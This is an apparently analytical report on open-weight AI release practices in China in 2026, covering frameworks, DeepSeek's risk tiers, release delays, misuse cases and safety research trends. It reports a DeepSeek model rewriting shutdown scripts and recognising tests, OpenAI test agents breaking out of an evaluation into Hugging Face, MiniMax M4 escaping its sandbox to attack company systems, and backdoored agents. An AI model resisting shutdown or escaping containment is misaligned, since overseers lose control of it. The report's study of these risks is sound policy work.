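There are decent reasons to avoid fixed numerical limits. Tests become too easy within months, and a limit based on an old test might soon stop every release or none. The draft export rules contain precise numbers for computing power and model size, but these are poor measures of danger. Still, a developer could choose its own limits before testing each model and publish them with the results. Outsiders would then know whether it had changed its limits after seeing the results, which they could not check for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

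The framework does offer a rougher guide, which compares a new model with the best closed ones:

- A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring.
- A model at about the same level needs standard tests and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below them needs only simpler tests and self-regulation by companies and their communities.

Allowing lighter checks for models "well below" the frontier suits Chinese developers, whose models usually trail the American leaders. Estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from about two to eight months, and the framework doesn't specify how many months behind counts as "well below". The rule also becomes more lenient whenever American companies make progress. If a Chinese model can build working attacks on hospital software and an American company then releases a much stronger closed model, the Chinese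 developer can argue for lighter checks even though its model is no less useful to a criminal.

In its audit of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, Concordia AI warned that weaker dangerous abilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use, especially without outside guardrails. A model months behind the frontier can still be the most dangerous one an attacker can run without supervision.

### Z.ai's interest, and who has to comply

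Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which had a lot at stake. Its co-founder Tang Jie had already defended open release. In late August, the company was about to publish the weights of a model that it said rivalled the best Western ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation that found the company's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind its American rivals in ability but far behind in safety.

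A framework that made open release look manageable would help such a company. The passage on GLM-5.3 is the clearest place where this interest may have affected the text. Tse and colleagues use the release as an example for others and cite Z.ai's own statement on X for what happened. They don't give the test results that persuaded the company to publish, so readers can't judge whether it was a good example.

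But much of the framework would be inconvenient for Z.ai. Hostile retraining of a very large model is expensive, and auditors with full access might find things the company would rather not disclose. A company that wanted only approval could have endorsed a much weaker document. Z.ai also knows from experience which measures a developer can carry out, and a safety organisation working alone might misjudge this. If Z.ai had much influence on the framework, it is more likely to have affected which limits were left out than which measures were recommended.

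Nothing obliges Z.ai or its competitors to use those measures. The framework only makes recommendations to developers in general, and no outside body checks whether they follow them. In its own voluntary framework, TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting certain uses, which might eventually give parts of the document more weight. European law could affect companies with customers in Europe sooner. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires the makers of the riskiest open models to test them against attackers and report serious incidents.

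A voluntary framework can still have some effect. If Z.ai publishes a model without testing a retrained copy, critics can point to a document in which it called for such tests. This criticism is weaker against a competitor that never endorsed the framework. While one company spends months on tests, a less careful competitor might publish a similar model, and the first company could then argue that its own release added little risk. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy has its own risk levels, so even companies that write rules may set different limits.

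### Small risks that add up

Tse and colleagues also recognise the problem of a baseline that rises with every release. Suppose that every new open model increases the expected number of serious cyberattacks by 10% compared with the models already available. After seven such releases, the number would have risen by a factor of

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

Attacks would have nearly doubled, even though no company would have made more than a small difference. Chinese developers together can easily publish seven strong models in a year.

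Under the framework, developers should periodically review whether the overall trend calls for a stricter threshold. This is sensible, but each developer controls only its own share of the trend. If Z.ai concluded that open models as a group had become too dangerous, it could hold back its next one while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba kept releasing theirs. Z.ai would lose customers and might prevent very little harm.

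Developers could make the problem easier to see by comparing each model with what people could download at a fixed date, such as January 2025, as well as with its latest competitors. The seventh company in the example would then have to report an increase of 95%, not just 10%. Somebody would still have to decide when the total was too high, and a regulator or standards committee is better placed to do that than seven competing companies.

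### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues list the risks that open release makes worse. They leave out loss of control and systemic risks (those that arise from AI's wider effects on society) for lack of substantial evidence, but say they will add either one if the evidence changes.

Despite this omission, the framework includes red lines for loss of control, so a developer should not publish a model that crosses one. It is unclear whether the extra safety margin for open weights also applies to loss of control. If it does, publication presumably increases that risk, since there would otherwise be no reason for the extra margin.

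There is a reasonable case for this view. A model capable of escaping human control might do so from its developer's own computers before anyone had decided whether to publish it, so keeping the weights private would not prevent the escape. Someone who downloads a model can also turn off the machine it runs on. And millions of customers may be using a closed model that has a dangerous flaw.

Concordia AI's shutdown test gives some evidence to the contrary, since the DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Three of the audit's five authors also contributed to the framework.

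The test compares a guarded model with an unguarded one, which only approximates a comparison of closed and open models, because a closed company could sell unguarded access and a downloader could install guardrails. But customers of a hosted service normally get its guardrails automatically, while downloaders have to add their own. If half of downloaders did so, and their guardrails worked as well as DeepSeek's, the average rate among downloaded copies would be 26%, still more than twice the rate for the guarded service.

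The percentages are less certain because the model often recognised the test. The result is evidence that people who download this model will see a warning sign more often, but it does not show that publishing the weights made a catastrophe more likely.

The framework's own warning that harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety training is another reason to doubt the exclusion. Tse and colleagues mainly have refusals in mind, but a model's willingness to accept shutdown may also come from its training, and it is not obvious why that would survive better. Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that a small amount of flawed data can make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects supports the same concern. Tse and colleagues also worry that models may form harmful intentions in their private reasoning while their answers look obedient. They ask developers to disclose how they monitor that reasoning,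 but nobody can make private users who download a model do the same monitoring.

Whatever the experiments show, publishing a model's weights also makes mistakes about loss of control harder to correct, because a company that discovers the problem late cannot withdraw the weights while it looks for the cause. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for misuse, so they ask for a wider margin of safety.

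The exclusion is therefore a weak reason for treating open and closed models alike. One shutdown test cannot establish how much publication raises the risk, but it justifies including loss of control provisionally, with the uncertainty stated. Evaluators could learn more by repeating the test on several open models, both with the guardrails downloaders actually install and after the kind of retraining ordinary businesses do.

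## What Chinese companies published, delayed or withheld

As of early December 2026, no Chinese developer seems to have permanently withheld a model's weights because it thought them too dangerous to publish. Several companies now wait a week or two between launching a model online and publishing its weights, but only Z.ai clearly gave safety as the reason. MiniMax limited some abilities in the public version of its newest model, and DeepSeek set conditions for publishing future ones. These practices are all new since R1. It is less clear how much they come from worry about misuse, since a delay also lets a company sell the model for a while without competition from other hosts.

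### From same-day release to a two-week wait

In 2025, the leading Chinese developers normally published a model's weights on the day they announced it. By the summer of 2026, customers could often pay to use the largest models before anyone could download them.

| Model | Launch | Wait for the weights | Licence, safety information and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | None | MIT License; DeepSeek published safety tests eight months later |
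| Alibaba Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | None | Apache 2.0 licence; a few sentences on filtering training data |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | None | Modified MIT License |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | None reported | Outside audit of the August update published in November |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | By 14 June 2026 | Probably some days | MIT License; no company results on cyber abilities or safeguards |
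| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 11 days | Publication date announced at launch; brief British and American government tests before it |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Two weeks announced | More safety tests and stronger safeguards |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 12 days | Publication date announced at launch |
| MiniMax M4 | Early December 2026 | No date reported | Some abilities only for selected Chinese institutions |

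The delay in releasing GLM-5.2's weights looks more like an unfinished launch than a precaution. On 14 June, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) noted that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model, but there were no weights yet, no independent test results and no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested. Nine days later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as an open-source model that had won praise in Silicon Valley over the weekend. Washington had just cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and The Context describes Z.ai as using the ban as a selling point.

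When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it announced a date in late July for releasing the model's weights, according to Lawfare. British and American evaluators tested the model in the meantime, but they had no results when Moonshot announced the date. The company could still have cancelled the release, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it planned to base the decision on a test.

### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

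Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting them that it wanted to do more testing and strengthen the safeguards.

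GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting flaws seems to have partly surprised Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai wanted the model to find flaws but did not intend it to score more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at turning them into attacks. If so, a developer cannot rely on its training plan to predict what a finished model can do.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Wagner is not entirely independent, because Concordia later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, but his claim would be easy to disprove if it were wrong.

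The public could use GLM-5.3 during those two weeks, although Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. SemiAnalysis (2026) lists the company's API, coding plan and development software as ways to use the model from the start. Subscriptions to the coding plan cost between $18 and $168 a month. Public access is compatible with a safety motive, because Z.ai could filter and monitor the hosted model.

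The fixed length of the delay is more of a problem. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation, so Z.ai announced the release before it had the results. A team that found something serious late in that period would have had to ask the company to break a public promise. The weights were apparently public by mid-September, when CAISI reported its findings on the model. Anthropic's researchers usually got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, so whatever Z.ai strengthened did little to stop them.

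Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still private. Flash has 320 billion parameters to the main model's 753 billion, and Z.ai released it under the MIT License after letting people try it under the pseudonym "Ox Alpha". If the two models were trained similarly, Flash may have some of the main model's hacking ability while costing less to run. Z.ai may have tested Flash and found it much weaker at hacking, which would justify treating the two models differently.

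The delay could still have helped defenders. On launch day Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, about nine per project, and invited maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers to repair nine flaws and for users to install the repairs, though Z.ai had presumably reported some of the flaws earlier.

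OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their most capable hacking models. They require organisations to register and have set no date for lifting the requirement, whereas Z.ai planned to end the restriction that its protections depended on. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model afterwards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would make the threat significantly worse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells closed models, and its own test agents had recently broken out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems.

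### What MiniMax left out of M4

MiniMax delayed releasing the parameters of M4, a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, and restricted some of its abilities in the public version, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). It offered those abilities separately to a few Chinese research institutions. During testing, M4 had broken modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly reported breaks. It had also combined several vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, which the company then strengthened.

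MiniMax was unusually frank about these results, but the value of the restriction depends on how the company imposed it. Trained-in refusals and server-side filters would do little to stop someone who had the weights. A public version that had never learned the skills would be safer for longer, though it would be hard to remove the model's codebreaking ability without damaging its mathematics and programming.

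MiniMax offered the abilities only to domestic institutions, which suggests that misuse was not its only concern. A software company in Germany could use them for defence just as well as a laboratory in Shanghai. Keeping them inside China would avoid trouble for MiniMax under the draft export rules on hacking technology. A new way to break encryption is also valuable to any government, which may want it kept secret for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

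Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced restrictions to curb misuse. In late October, six days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, Concordia AI's newsletter ran the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense". These restrictions raise the same question as MiniMax's. Global Times, the state newspaper Ma writes for, presents them as evidence of Chinese responsibility, so the article is better evidence of what the companies announced than of how well the restrictions work.

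### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It seems to be the most detailed set of release conditions from a Chinese company. An earlier DeepSeek document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, mainly explained how the company's models work and was intended to help people use them properly.

The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators ask three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available to users of a particular channel would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 illustrates the second question with deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. That lack of inclination is less reassuring when the weights are published,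 because someone who downloads the model can train it to deceive.

DeepSeek requires separate approvals for offering a model through its hosted service and for publishing the model's weights, so it may decide that a model is safe enough to host but not to publish. Before publishing the weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its hosted service. Those areas include loss of control, which Tse and colleagues left off their list of risks that open release makes worse.

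Removing the filters is a sensible minimum, but the model keeps its trained-in refusals, so the test may still understate what a downloader could do. For its more capable models, DeepSeek partly addresses this by preferring protections that still work after publication.

It assigns each model one of three levels in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Level | The model's position in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
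|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict protections, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

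DeepSeek draws on the categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for its red lines. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company does not use an overall ranking to set the levels. Such a ranking could miss a model that is mediocre on average but leads the field in one dangerous subject.

Even within one subject, a model's level may depend on the test. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Mythos 5, but 54.4% at building exploits, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If DeepSeek had made GLM-5.3, the first result would have put the model in L3 and the second in L2. A company that wanted to publish could choose the test that gave the lower level, unless it had committed to a set of tests beforehand.

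The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate a model to be organisationally independent of those who manage its release, which should protect evaluators from some pressure. But the committee that makes the final decision includes managers and product staff, who may have a stake in releasing the model, and no outsider has a guaranteed seat.

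If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It may pause it, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek has far fewer options after publication, when it will follow news and research about its published models and accept reports from the public.

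Outsiders will be able to check some of this, because DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose release, including a summary of the test results and the reasons for its decision. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin. The company also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Readers may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how large it was.

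The policy also seems hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual licence. 程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are to cover the harms in all four areas. The MIT License, which DeepSeek normally uses, does not restrict what people may use a model for. DeepSeek would have to add conditions to that licence or rely on terms that bind only customers of its hosted service.

### How a rival's release can change the level

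DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model's level can drop without the model changing. Suppose evaluators score cyberattack ability from 0 to 100. The best open-weight model scores 60, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidates that score 55, 65 and 82. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's 65 candidate moves to a lower level because it no longer outscores the best open-weight model.

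| DeepSeek's candidate | Level before the rival's release | Level after it |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | L1 |
| 65 | L2 | L1 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 |

The candidate at 65 no longer needs a red-line analysis or the special approval that L2 requires, even though it is as useful to an attacker as it was the day before.

The change matters most if the candidate is over a red line. Suppose DeepSeek's experts would put the red line for cyberattack at 63. Before the rival's release, they would analyse the candidate at 65, find it over the line, and presumably stop it. After the release, the rules for L1 wouldn't require that analysis, and the level itself would no longer serve as a warning. The ordinary assessment might still reveal the problem, and DeepSeek could still refuse to publish because the remaining risk was unacceptable.

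DeepSeek could defend the change by arguing that it adds little marginal risk, since holding back a model that scores 65 protects few people once anyone can download one that scores 70. This argument is fair if the two models are otherwise alike, but attackers also care about price. In British tests, a long simulated attack cost about a fortieth as much with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with GLM-5.2. Comparing only the models' abilities leaves out the harm that a weaker model could add by being much cheaper to run, which could be considerable.

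Özcan and colleagues made a similar objection to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. DeepSeek does recognise that small additions to risk can accumulate. It asks evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. In the example, evaluators could use this record to note that the candidate at 65 had once needed a stricter review. The experts would decide how much weight to give it.

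DeepSeek's policy would work better if every developer adopted it, because the reference would then rise only after a red-line analysis and a committee's approval. Publishing an L1 model can't raise the reference, since L1 models are by definition weaker than the best open model. At present, a competitor with no such policy can raise it for everyone.

The closed reference also moves, so DeepSeek's rules become more lenient as American companies release more capable models. If one of those companies offered a model that scored 90, DeepSeek's candidate at 82 would fall from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented safety margin. If training pauses like those at OpenAI and Anthropic kept the best closed models from improving, DeepSeek's models could reach L3 sooner and face stricter rules.

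For now, the policy may not restrict DeepSeek much. Concordia's audit found V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities below those of the best open models in every area it tested, so by November the model would probably have counted as L1 in all of them. The policy will restrict DeepSeek more when the company next has the strongest open model.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

The commercial explanation for a delay is strongest for Moonshot, which sold access to Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro for 11 or 12 days before publishing them and announced the dates in advance. But it had to stop taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch, so it gained less from the wait than it might have. It may have chosen K3's date before it knew how popular the model would be.

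American pressure on Moonshot that July was about copying. According to Lawfare, a White House official accused the company of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, and the treasury secretary mentioned sanctions. Waiting eleven days to publish the weights would not have addressed that accusation.

Z.ai's motives are harder to separate. It restricted the most sensitive features to partners, which it had no need to do if it only wanted two weeks of exclusive sales. Extra customers may not have been worth much to it, either. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence described the company as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing" and expected the cost of running AI agents to increase its losses, as eWeek reported. On the other hand, a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for it. (Investors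 were not impressed, and Z.ai's shares fell by nearly 4% that day.)

Other models have stayed closed, apparently for ordinary business reasons. ByteDance has never opened its main Doubao models. It set up a new safety department in the autumn of 2026, according to Concordia AI, but by then it had been selling Doubao as a closed product for years. Baidu kept Ernie 5.0 closed after opening Ernie 4.5, and Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max while opening other Qwen3 models.

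Alibaba later published a version of Qwen3.8-Max, so it does not always keep its largest models for paying customers. TechNode reported that Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B the day after DeepSeek announced its policy. The name indicates that the model has 35 billion parameters, which is fairly small. A company might publish a small model first because it is less dangerous, is finished sooner, or competes less with the larger model the company wants to sell.

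Safety and profit also lead to the same result under DeepSeek's L3. If a model is too dangerous to publish but safe enough to host, DeepSeek can sell access to it while no open rival is as good. A manager who wanted the revenue would have little reason to argue with a cautious evaluator. The decision would be harder for an L2 model if a competitor were about to publish something similar, or for a model too dangerous even to host. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

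DeepSeek may have had European customers in mind as well. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and its accompanying code of practice lists nearly the same four areas. A company that wants to keep European business has a reason to produce such a document whether or not it publishes its weights.

It may become harder to tell whether a company is withholding weights for safety or for commercial reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese companies were trying several ways to make money from open weights and that none was certain to last. A company that stopped publishing because free weights brought in too few customers could claim that it stopped for safety. A safety motive would be more convincing if the company held a model back without selling access to it in the meantime, or cancelled a release after the model failed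 a test. No Chinese company is publicly known to have done either.

### Recorded misuse

There are few reliable public cases of serious misuse of a published Chinese model. The most serious is the breach of several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if that account is right, keeping the weights private could have stopped the attacker only if the tool used downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's hosted service.

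In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. This is evidence that attackers are automating their work, but the attack didn't necessarily use a Chinese open-weight model. An agent is the software that directs a language model, and open-source agents can also run on closed models.

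Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's test agents. The company used GLM-5.2 because guardrails had stopped American models from helping. The incident supports the cybersecurity experts who argued that restrictions on closed models hurt defenders.

The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Nobody keeps records of what people do with private copies, so investigators may learn which model an attacker used only if the attacker leaves the software behind. The most capable models are also recent. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about three months by early December, and criminals need time to build tools around a model and victims need time to discover a breach.

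Lawfare predicts that people will use very capable open models for hacking that embarrasses the Communist Party, and that Chinese regulators will then restrict releases. So far, the companies have acted before the regulators. The South Korean breaches can't have been the reason Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, because they happened more than a month after it announced the delay. They could have influenced DeepSeek, which published its policy about two months after the breaches.

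## What Chinese safety researchers study

Chinese groups published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, nearly four times the monthly average of two years earlier. The growth began well before DeepSeek released R1. The totals don't show whether researchers turned towards the problems of open release, such as safeguards that downloaders can remove or copies that nobody can trace. The leading institutes' stated priorities are mostly AI agents, testing and loss of control.

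### How Concordia AI selects and sorts papers

The figures come from Concordia AI, which has reported on AI safety in China every year since 2023. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published eight months before R1, explains the method. The team collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, starting with April 2023. They kept only those about frontier models, by which they mainly meant large models and AI for scientific research, and sorted them into six categories:

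- Alignment is work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it beneficial.
- Robustness covers resistance to attacks and other outside disturbances.
- Systemic safety covers wider risks, including cyberattack, scientific misuse and fake content.
- Evaluations look for dangerous abilities.
- Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a model.
- Other monitoring includes work on hidden triggers and on how well a model judges its own certainty.

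Alignment was the largest category in 2024. Interpretability was much smaller, partly because Concordia leaves out work on small models, which many interpretability researchers use.

Concordia's six categories did not include one for open release, and papers relevant to it were spread across several of them. Concordia put unlearning under alignment and watermarking under systemic safety. A paper on training away a model's refusals could reasonably go under alignment or robustness. Even exact shares for all six categories would therefore not show how much work dealt with open weights, which would require going through Concordia's database paper by paper.

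The selection rules may also leave out some relevant work. Testing whether filtered training data makes a model safer usually requires training one from scratch, which most universities can afford only at small sizes. Concordia also excludes AI security, including protecting model weights from theft. A method for proving that one company's model is a disguised copy of another's might count as security, although it would also help investigators trace an altered open model.

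Deciding which work counts as Chinese also takes some judgement. Concordia's list of key safety groups in 2024 included Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

### Growth before and after R1

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the newer totals, from Concordia's July 2026 report. Together with those from 2024, they cover about three years:

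| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 on average |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Monthly output rose about two and a half times between the first two periods, both of which ended before R1. It rose nearly as much again by June 2025, but that took well over a year. In the next ten months, it rose a bit less than 60%. If R1 had set off a lasting burst of safety research, growth should have sped up in those ten months, but it apparently didn't. A short burst in the spring of 2025 could be hidden between the second and third figures. The last two figures are also for single months, which conference deadlines can easily push up or down.

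The number of key research groups also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually supervise the work, on at least three papers. More groups meet that threshold when everyone publishes more, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that 17 new groups took up AI safety.

Growth of this kind can make almost any topic look newly popular. If 5% of the papers had dealt with tampering throughout, the number of tampering papers would have almost quadrupled, from fewer than one a month in early 2024 to nearly three in April 2026, without any change in researchers' priorities. Monthly numbers this small also vary by chance. If papers appeared independently at an average of 2.85 a month, about one month in six would have five or more.

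A change in the share of papers about tampering would be better evidence, especially when compared with the same share outside China. If it rose from 4% to 8% in China and from 4% to 7% elsewhere (invented figures), most of the Chinese increase would probably reflect a worldwide trend, since researchers everywhere can download Chinese models and read the same experiments.

Open weights may also have increased the number of papers without affecting their topics. Twenty of the 28 key groups are at universities, which can rarely train large models themselves. Once Alibaba and DeepSeek published their models' weights, a university team could retrain one of the models or study its internal workings, and the resulting paper would meet Concordia's requirement that the research concern large models. In this way, R1 could have contributed to a rise in interpretability papers without making anyone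 more worried about misuse.

### Work on removal, tracing and spread

Before R1, Chinese groups were already working on several problems that open release makes harder. *Emulated Disalignment*, a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, questioned open access to language models in early 2024. Around the same time, Fudan University's language-processing group and ByteDance's Responsible AI team each published papers on unlearning. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put one of ByteDance's papers on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. Reliable unlearning would make models safer to publish, but ByteDance keeps its main models closed, so it presumably had other reasons for the research.

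The same two groups worked on watermarks for text written by language models. These watermarks are also useful to a company with a closed model, which may want to identify its own output or comply with labelling rules. They are less useful for tracing an open model than a mark in the weights would be.

Another pre-R1 paper dealt with a danger to people who download models. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent gave AI agents backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input triggers them. Concordia AI describes the attacks as substantially successful against agents that shopped online or used software tools. A shop that installs an altered model from an unknown account could be exposed to such an attack, and testing the model with ordinary requests might not reveal it. The finding is less useful for preventing misuse, since a criminal who downloads a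 model doesn't need to hide anything from it.

Work on what happens to models after release seems to be coming from lawyers as well as engineers. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, who proposed the public risk assessment centre, would sort open models by how much harm their spread could do. AI Safety in China summarises their three tiers:

- Limited risk means low capability or restricted distribution.
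- Medium risk means that a model has both civilian and harmful uses, but its distribution can be controlled.
- High risk means that a capable model would be a serious threat if malicious people obtained it.

The middle tier hardly fits a model that anyone can download, so for open weights the scheme depends mostly on capability. Liao and Zhang also want China to watch for backdoors in foreign open models, which is as much about protecting China from other countries as about the risks of its own releases. Their scheme is a policy proposal, so it doesn't include a tested way to track where models go.

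The newsletter also features technical papers, which give a rough idea of what its editors found interesting. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the first issue after R1, featured work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI more capable than the people supervising it. Late in 2025, the selection included work on safe protein models and agents that copy themselves. A later issue, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, featured work on agent security, interpretability and AI for science. These selections show no obvious turn towards open weights, though a few editors' choices are weak evidence about a whole field.

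Chinese institutions responded quickly to the dangers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread fast in China in early 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the first warning from a government vulnerability database came on 5 February. By early April, the national cybersecurity emergency team had issued guidance, TC260 had drafted rules for installing and using the software, and several research groups had published work on it. Tsinghua University and Ant Group had designed a security framework, the Beijing AI Safety Institute had built an auditing tool, and CAICT and two universities had reported a vulnerability and released a patch.

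R1 spread at least as fast as OpenClaw, but it apparently had no comparable effect on research into tampering. One likely reason is that OpenClaw could harm the people who installed it, for instance by leaking their data, so they, their employers and their cloud providers wanted solutions. People harmed by a model whose safeguards have been removed may never have heard of the model, and may well live in another country.

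### The institutes' stated priorities

CnAISDA, the network founded in 2025 to represent China abroad, has little research agenda of its own. Singer and colleagues say it differs from other recent networks of this kind by concentrating on catastrophic risks. But its members range from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to CCID, an industrial research centre that has done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to represent development interests.

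CnAISDA helped to promote a set of voluntary company commitments that were first published before R1 and revised after it. The first version appeared in December 2024, and the second in July 2025 at a session CnAISDA organised at the World AI Conference. Five of the original six commitments, on safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency, stayed the same. The sixth was to advance frontier safety research. According to Concordia AI, the revision to this commitment added the prevention of frontier risks and stronger assessment of abuse in high-risk settings, but dropped the mention of agents and robots. The second version also added a commitment to take part in international discussions.

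The line on abuse applies equally to closed chatbots, and the 22 companies that had signed by then included phone makers such as Vivo and Honor. R1 and the open models that followed it may have had some influence on the line, but the revision doesn't mention weights, as it probably would have if it had been written with open release in mind.

At the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory announced a family of projects called SafeWork. One was the risk management framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The others were a faster way of training safe reasoning models, a model trained to reason about safety before answering, and a method for formally verifying code written by AI agents, in which a computer checks a proof that the code does what it should. The laboratory wants safety to improve in step with capability, an idea its director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier. The model trained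 to reason about safety is the most relevant of these projects to open release, provided that its safety reasoning remains after retraining.

TC260's AI safety working group, which Zhou also chairs, has a more practical list. Its priorities and those of the others compare as follows:

| Body and date | Stated priorities | Closest connection to open release |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's company commitments, July 2025 | Safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency, frontier risks, international work | Assessing abuse in high-risk settings |
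| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Risk framework, formal verification, safety training and reasoning | Safety behaviour trained into the model |
| TC260, April 2026 | Grading AI applications, companies' safety maturity, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, data protection | Guardrails that downloaders could install |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Testing, loss of control, secure test facilities, trustworthy design, verification | Design methods that could include durable safeguards |

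TC260's list may partly reflect the age of its plans. The committee published its plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, to implement a framework that had covered open models only lightly. By April 2026 it had revised the framework but not the plan. Zhou's group was considering a new plan, and at the group's first meeting Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks. The committee's clear statement about open models came in version 3.0 of the framework, five months after the priority list, so it may influence the next set of standards.

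The last row is an international research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its steering committee includes Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, leading figures in CnAISDA, and Concordia's Brian Tse. The part on risk assessment has a section on loss of control but none on open weights. Research on durable safeguards would fit under the design of trustworthy systems, so the difference is only in headings, but it suggests how the contributors divide up the field.

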